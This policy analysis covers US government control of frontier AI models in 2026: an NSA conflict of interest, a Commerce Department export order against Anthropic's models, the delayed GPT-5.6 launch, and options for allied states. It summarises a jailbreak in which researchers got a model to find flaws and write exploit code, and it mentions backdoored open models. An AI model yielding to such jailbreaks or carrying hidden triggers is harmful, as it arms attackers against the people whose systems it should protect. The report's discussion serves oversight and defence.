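- Contracts: agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.
- Weapons: the Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September.

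The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the rule on contracts could apply to a company that keeps insisting on exclusions. An exception could still let the NSA continue using that company's model.

Having several suppliers would help with the problem the NSA had in June. If two suppliers are each available 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will be available 99.75% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same event can stop both, such as an export-control order that covers every frontier model. The agency also has to test and secure each model and train its staff to use it.

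The rule on control, which requires approval for changes, protects soldiers from a sudden update that breaks something, but it could also leave them with an old model. The lead over Chinese models is about six months, so an approval process that took that long could use up the whole advantage.

EPIC, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law, but it doesn't address Anthropic's worry about mass surveillance that the law might allow.

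### When the user is also the judge

The NSA now has roles that can conflict. It reportedly uses Mythos to attack foreign networks, and it also takes part in the clearinghouse, where it might learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them. Its Director, General Rudd, who also heads Cyber Command, decides which models count as covered frontier models. The June memorandum also gives him a role in setting the standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

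These interests could bias a judgement in either direction. An agency that relies on a model might play down its dangers to avoid restrictions on it. It might also exaggerate them, because under the executive order a designation can lead to early access and a say in which outsiders get the model next. With individual software flaws, the temptation is simply to keep them secret, because a flaw is much less useful against a foreign target once the software's maker has fixed it. The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its exploit.

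There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted a judgement about an AI model, but its assessments are classified, so outsiders probably wouldn't find out. There is also a good argument for keeping the jobs together, because people who break into networks know best what would help an attacker. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, partly to share expertise. Congress made the opposite choice about nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted and regulated the industry.

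For AI models, the government could keep the NSA's expertise in the tests and move the decisions elsewhere:

- Testing: CAISI runs the tests, and NSA specialists contribute secret techniques. Either side can attach a written dissent.
- Designation: the National Cyber Director decides after reading both opinions.
- Flaws: the clearinghouse sends every confirmed flaw to the software's maker within a fixed number of days, and the NSA's offensive teams can't see it first.
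- Audit: an inspector general checks a sample of decisions and reports to the congressional intelligence committees.

The president could make most of these changes by amending the executive order. CAISI would need classified computers and more staff with security clearances. Ten specialists at an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4 million a year, which is 40% of CAISI's budget but very little for the government as a whole. Finding ten specialists would be harder than paying them, since many people with the right skills already work for the NSA or earn far more at AI companies. A second opinion might also take a week of a 30-day review, and sharing secret techniques with another agency would make a leak more likely. The NSA would also lose some ways into foreign networks, because software makers would fix flaws it might have used.

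The National Cyber Director, Cairncross, isn't neutral either. He works for a president who wants American AI to dominate, and he has promoted American models abroad. Giving him the decision might replace a bias towards using powerful models with a bias towards selling them, so the written dissents and the audit probably matter more than who signs the designation.

A cheaper alternative would leave the decision at the NSA but give it to the agency's defensive staff and exclude the offensive teams. The agency could do this within weeks and without new money. But both groups would still answer to Rudd, who could overrule the defensive staff without anyone outside the agency knowing.

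## Restricting access: the export-control order of June 2026

If officials think a model is too dangerous to be available to everyone while defenders patch their systems, they can try to restrict who uses it. The US Commerce Department did this to a frontier model for the first time on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for selected partners in Project Glasswing. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

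### From the order to the restoration

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the compliance deadline at 90 minutes. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". That included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover.

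The rest of the case took less than four weeks:

- 14 June: more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions.
- 15 June: Anthropic's senior technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department.
- 18 June: four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, send Lutnick 12 questions.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sues the government.
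- 26 June: Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only.
- 30 June: Lutnick lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.
- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June covered the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

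According to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes more specific promises, including early government access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

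### How export control reaches a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so an engineer can export it by email. If she shows a Russian colleague in Ohio the controlled plans for a jet engine, the law treats this as an export to Russia, even though nothing has left the country. This "deemed export" rule explains how an export order could cover people inside the United States. The regulations don't count permanent residents as "foreign persons", so the order probably covered fewer people than the phrase "foreign nationals" in most press reports suggests.

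Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions without first publishing a rule. Nvidia received one in 2025 about chip exports to China. These letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

He cited two legal powers. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

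Applying these powers to Fable 5 was new in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. First, the department treated the model itself as the controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. Second, the department treated remote access to the model as an export, although customers receive only the model's answers and never the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters don't think the department already has that power.

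According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything by answering a foreigner's prompt. The answer does cross a border, and if it contains a working exploit, the department may have good grounds to control it. But that would justify a rule about certain answers more easily than a ban on a service people use mostly for ordinary work.

Legion's lawsuit could have tested the order, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The four representatives also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. These legal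 doubts matter to officials because a company that expects to win in court might refuse to obey the next order.

### Four explanations for the order

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a risk that the law allows him to act on but gave no facts to show that it was real. Officials, companies and journalists have since offered four explanations for the restrictions.

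The evidence is strongest for the jailbreak. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. According to the administration's account, as reported by Axios, Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

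Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and called the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published those results.

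The government lifted the controls once the new classifier was ready, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered. But the jailbreak can't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, because partners with access to that model could already use its hacking abilities without one.

A dispute over one of those partners explains that part better. White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations to receive early access to the new Mythos, and the government had approved it. Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and didn't identify them for several days, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미 정부, 미토스 사전사용 명단서 ‘중국 연계 의혹’ 한국 통신사 확인해*, a South Korean article relaying the Post's report. One of them was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of ties to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026) reports that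 WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom. Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the government objected.

SK Telecom denies having any such ties. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that SK Telecom's parent group has major business interests in China and owned part of a Chinese state telephone company until 2009. That is thin evidence of a security risk, and nobody has shown publicly that anyone in China reached Mythos through SK Telecom. But the episode fits the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence, and the approved list of 26 June addressed this problem. A source told Semafor that suspected access by a China-linked group was "partly" the reason for the order, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Semafor, WIRED and the Post may have spoken to the same few officials,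 so their reports may not be independent confirmations.

A third explanation is that government tests had alarmed officials. Senator Warner quoted General Rudd's remark about classified systems the day before the order, though the timing alone proves little. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* provides better evidence. It relays an official's comment to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the NSA's red teams, who could have used it to find the weaknesses that needed fixing.

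The last explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, which was still in court. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Against it, the government restored the models in less than three weeks, and that month it asked OpenAI, the supplier the Pentagon had turned to instead, to hold back a model too. The quarrel more plausibly explains why officials doubted Anthropic's assurances and gave it 90 minutes than why they issued the order.

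The most likely explanation is WIRED's, that the jailbreak and the partner dispute came within days of each other and destroyed the White House's confidence in the company. Together, the two events also explain why the order covers both models. They call for separate remedies, though, with a better classifier to guard against jailbreaks of the public product and more careful vetting of partners.

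### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had reported to officials. Sam Altman announced this as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and, according to Axios, said such government reviews were not sustainable.

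The request had delayed the broad launch by about 12 days when the clearance was reported on 8 July. No law or order required the delay, and the review framework under Executive Order 14409 didn't exist yet. OpenAI therefore agreed to a review with no published criteria or time limit, two weeks after the government forced its closest competitor to withdraw a product.

### A voluntary scheme backed by orders

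A company in the United States can lawfully release a frontier model without the government's permission, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government still controls releases by deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that companies comply because they have seen what could happen if they don't.

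Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing a model after launch costs a company ten times as much as waiting two weeks for clearance. Waiting is then cheaper on average if ignoring the government's request carries more than a 10% chance of an order. After 12 June, few companies would have put the chance lower. A single order can therefore lead companies to comply with many later requests, even if the government never issues another.

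Anthropic's behaviour after the restoration also supports the critics. On 30 June the company no longer needed a licence for either model, yet it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader standard than preventing diversion to a foreign military.

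The case for the government is that it had to act within days, using existing law. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the order but accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile user real advantages against fragile banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. A mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken release, because a company can restore a service but can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action.

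Critics object mostly to how the government used its power. Transformer calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, relied on one company's report, and had no agreed threshold for danger. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could show favouritism by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or by letting only one political party be a "trusted partner" before an election. It gives no evidence that either has happened, though the scheme's rules are secret.

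Graylin and Rosenwasser stress the commercial damage. They argue that foreign customers will see American AI as unreliable after a ban that takes effect overnight, and that Chinese open-weight models are the easiest replacement. They present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order, but Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the order can have affected only its timing and marketing. They also argue that the ban locked most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is probably an exaggeration too, since many of those people are citizens or permanent residents. The warning about customers' trust is more convincing, especially as it applies to allied governments that had been using the models for defence.

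The critics are right that the scheme works much like licensing, and it lacks the protections that licensing laws usually provide. Congress could let the government restrict a model for a few weeks in an emergency, if officials state their reasons and a court can review them. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, with a possible congressional override. Such a law would also help the government, because its next order would have a stronger legal basis than a disputed reading of export rules.

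### Deciding when a restriction is worth it

An official deciding whether to restrict a model can compare the harm that a restriction would prevent with its cost. It is worth imposing if

p × a × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the harm it would do if it is, a is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of the restriction. Suppose p is 0.2, L is 100 and C is 5. If the restriction would prevent a fifth of the harm, its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, which is less than the cost. If it would prevent half, the benefit is 10. The restriction is worth imposing only if it would prevent more than a quarter of the harm (a > 0.25).

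The value of a falls as rivals catch up, because someone who can't use the restricted model will use another one that is equally good. To see how fast it falls, suppose that the harm would be spread evenly over a year and that the restriction keeps out 80% of dangerous users, while the rest get in through stolen accounts or American front companies. Suppose also that the restriction prevents nothing once a rival's unrestricted model is as capable. If that happens after g months, then

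a = 0.8 × g/12

| Time until an unrestricted rival catches up | a | Expected harm prevented | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.60 | 12 | Yes |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 months | 0.27 | 5.3 | Barely |
| 3 months | 0.20 | 4 | No |
| Already caught up | 0 | 0 | No |

With these numbers, the restriction stops being worthwhile when the lead is less than about 3.75 months. The central estimate of China's lag in cyber is about six months and the cautious one is four, so small differences in the estimate would reverse an official's conclusion about many models. The conclusion can also change over time, because a model that is six months ahead at release may be only three months ahead three months later, and restricting it would then no longer be worthwhile.

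For the June order, *a* depends on which capability worried officials. Anthropic reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. If the jailbreak exposed only this, *a* was zero, and no estimate of the harm could justify the order. But officials might have feared that the jailbreak would lead to the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which no Chinese model was known to match. With a rival six months behind, *a* would be 0.4, and the order would be justified if the chance of the jailbreak leading to that ability was above 12.5%. On the evening of 12 June, an official who had only Amazon's report could reasonably have put the chance above that threshold.

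One check was to run the same tasks on weaker models, which shows whether a jailbreak has exposed anything new. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had made this comparison. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it.

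The harm from a ban, C, can also change. It was high in June partly because Americans lost the models too, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect customers' nationality. If Anthropic could shut out only foreigners and this lowered C from 5 to 3, the dividing line for a would fall from 0.25 to 0.15. The government could then justify a ban more easily, and foreign customers would have more reason to expect one.

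Officials can abuse L most easily. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 can justify a restriction that prevents only 2.5% of the harm, and no test can show that the larger figure is wrong. Officials should therefore estimate a and C, by testing rival models and asking defenders what they would lose, before anyone proposes a figure for the worst that could happen.

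## What allied and smaller states can do

A government that hosts no leading AI developer has to judge companies' capability claims with less evidence than one that does, and a US government order can cut off access to a model its hospitals and power companies already use. Nearly every government is in this position. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them.

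### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

When Anthropic shut off its two newest models, organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia lost a tool for finding flaws in critical systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Three days after the shutdown, G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the danger of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he also warned that American AI companies would lose value and promised more money for French ones.

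Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* reports that France announced that week that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French competitor, probably in 2027. Germany's digital minister called for home-grown products, while its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

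There was no sign of a comparable public protest from Tokyo or Seoul. Britain had begun looking for partners before the order. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but denied that this would weaken its relationship with the United States (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

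At the summit, several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* describes a system in which each country's cyber security authority would vet the organisations that wanted access. This might have helped with the quarrel over SK Telecom, because South Korean officials could have vouched for the company or warned against it. But Washington would have had to trust their judgement, and the summit ended without a deal.

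### Can a company share its model with a foreign government?

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites an American official as saying the administration wanted to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

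UK AISI had already missed one model, Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model when the company released it. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, while the American official called the request the policy for "every new frontier model". These accounts can both be right if the American review of Astra finished first, in which case the policy delays allies' access without blocking it. Even so, if the US review takes 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31, an ally has no time to test it before the public gets it.

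The administration then changed its mind. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Few smaller states could offer Washington as much as Britain, which still had to ask for access.

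*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the White House's testing framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, because the framework hasn't been published. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that the criteria for approved organisations are also secret. Even if the framework doesn't mention allies, the Commerce Department could send a developer another letter like the one in June. A foreign official can at least ask a developer in writing whether Washington has limited what the developer may share.

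### Judging a claim without the model

A government that cannot test a model itself can most easily rely on an ally's test, provided that the ally shares the test conditions and the number of attempts as well as the conclusion. It can also run its own tests on open-weight models. If the best open model breaks into a replica of the national water company's network, officials can assume that the best American models could too, and probably could have several months earlier. If it fails, officials learn little about the American models, because those are stronger.

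A company can also prove part of its claim without handing over the model. The government picks a program it uses, the company runs the model on it, and government engineers check whether the reported flaws are real. This is better evidence than an announcement because the company didn't choose the target. But a foreign company, and possibly its government, then knows about flaws in software the state depends on. A program that other countries also use would be safer to test than one that runs the state's own tax system.

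Once a model is on sale, testers can try the public version. They might start by checking whether its safeguards work in the national language, since nobody else is likely to.

### What independence costs

Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for almost every state to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but they think most states can afford to run, deploy and govern models. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

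| Option | Cost | What the state gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Its own judgement of models | Developers can refuse it access to closed models |
| Agreement on guaranteed access | Mostly political concessions | Warning, exemptions and a way to complain | Washington can break it |
| Computers at home to run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A service that is hard to switch off from abroad | Open models are some months behind |
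| Open model adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Better results in the national language | It inherits the original's faults |
| Frontier model | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027 | A top model under its own control | The cost keeps rising, and the chips are foreign |

A state can set up a testing institute. LawAI reports that Germany's National Security Council decided to do so on 8 June, four days before the American order. A small state may do better to pay for a share of a neighbour's institute, because skilled testers are scarce and cost about as much in a small country as in a large one. Testers can also help find security flaws at home. In Britain, two government pilots that used frontier AI identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

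A contract with the developer doesn't guarantee access, because the developer has to obey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. Paul Röttger, a researcher at Oxford quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, would tie access to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. Trade threats suit a state with something to withhold, such as the Netherlands, which is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

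A state without such leverage may have to make concessions, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China. Such a state could also ask to host an American model in its own data centres, but Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects US security officials to worry that someone would steal the model.

Even a good agreement may not remove the fear that access will be cut off. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

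Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost a state about $2 million, and it would also have to pay for servers, electricity and staff. It would need many more chips to serve a whole government.

Several governments already build on Chinese open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think, both based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government. The UAE also has its own Falcon models and close ties to Washington, so using Qwen doesn't mean a government has sided with Beijing.

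If the government runs the model on its own servers, it does not have to send its data to China. But the developer could have trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances that testers never try. Moonshot itself warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. The government should therefore limit what the model can change without a person's approval. It should also store a copy of the weights, because Beijing could stop new releases, and reports in July suggested that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open models.

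States can also build their own computing capacity. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI is too small to compete in training, but running a finished model takes far less computing power. Most national projects still depend on American partners and chips. A ban on chip exports would stop them from expanding, though the chips already installed would normally keep working.

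**A national or shared frontier model.** The cost of a frontier model's final training run has been growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the trend continues, a run in 2030 will cost about $14 billion at the slower rate and $43 billion at the faster rate. Woodward and Rogoyski note that shortages of power, money and data may slow this growth, but even then a small state could not keep up.

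The European Union is a harder case because it aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including money for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, wants an "Airbus moment", referring to the aircraft maker that European countries built together. Röttger doesn't think Europe can compete with models like Mythos. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, says the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

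A shared model a year behind the frontier would be much cheaper, because training methods keep getting more efficient. But Chinese developers already give away models that are closer to the frontier than that. A European model would mainly be insurance in case they stop releasing them, which is probably worth something to the EU as a whole but not to one small member.

### Do restrictions push allies towards Chinese models?

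RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits could help Chinese companies outsell American ones abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar argument using figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

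That is a huge shift, but it is poor evidence about the June order. The article appeared on 1 July, so nearly all the growth must have come before the order. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, who, unlike a defence ministry, can switch to a cheaper model in minutes. Rio's model, like Z.ai's, came out too soon after the order to have been built in response.

American companies use open models too. The Little Tech Association, which lobbies for such models, cited a survey of companies backed by the investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of respondents ran most of their work on open models. Price and control therefore matter even to customers that export orders are not meant to exclude.

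European officials have instead favoured European suppliers. Paris chose a French supplier over Palantir, and the Commission talked about European capability. Allied governments may still end up using Chinese model weights because European models are too weak, but Europe would share the blame for that with Washington. A better test of the claim would compare how the share of Chinese models changed after 12 June among foreign and American customers. A larger rise among foreign customers would suggest that the order had driven them away from American models.

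The security benefit of restricting foreign access to AI might be worth any lost sales. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. Wide foreign access can therefore let in users Washington wants to keep out, though the example also shows how easily those users can get around a country-based ban.

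Restricting allies' access to American models for security reasons can also weaken security. When an ally moves to an open model, the American company can no longer watch for misuse, and the ally's defenders have a weaker tool. Customers were already moving to open models, and restrictions will probably speed this up, especially among those who care about price, but the public data don't show by how much.

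### Choosing between a better model and a safer supply

Suppose a mid-sized country wants AI to help protect its power, water and hospital networks. An American model costs $15 million a year and would prevent $100 million of damage. An open model about six months behind costs $20 million a year to run on government computers and would prevent $60 million, or 60% as much. That percentage comes from how many attack steps Kimi K3 completed on The Last Ones compared with the best American models, which is only a rough guide to a model's value in defence. The other numbers are invented.

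In a year without a cut-off, the American model is worth $85 million after costs and the open one $40 million. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. A cut-off of that length at a random time would cost the country only roughly $5 million of protection. The American model would have to be off for more than five months a year before the open one became the better choice.

However, Washington is most likely to restrict a model just after someone finds a dangerous use for it, when the country may need it most. If half of the year's preventable damage would fall in one bad month, and q is the chance that a cut-off covers that month, the American model alone is worth 85 − 50q, in millions of dollars. The country could also keep the open model on standby for another $10 million a year. During a cut-off, the standby would prevent 60% of the bad month's damage, so the two models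 together are worth 75 − 20q.

| Choice | q = 0 | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model only | $85m | $75m | $60m |
| Open model only | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| American model, own standby | $75m | $71m | $65m |
| American model, standby shared with neighbours for $4m | $81m | $77m | $71m |

A state's own standby is worth paying for if q is above about 33%, and one shared with neighbours is worth paying for if q is above about 13%. After June, an official could easily defend an estimate above 13% but would struggle to defend one above 33%, so sharing looks like the best choice for most mid-sized states. The neighbours would have to agree beforehand who gets the computers first, because a cut-off would probably hit all of them at once.

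A second American supplier is a poor substitute for the standby, since one order could cover both companies. The standby also has to work when it is needed, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend practising the switch regularly. A country that has never tried it should assume that the first attempt will take most of the bad month.
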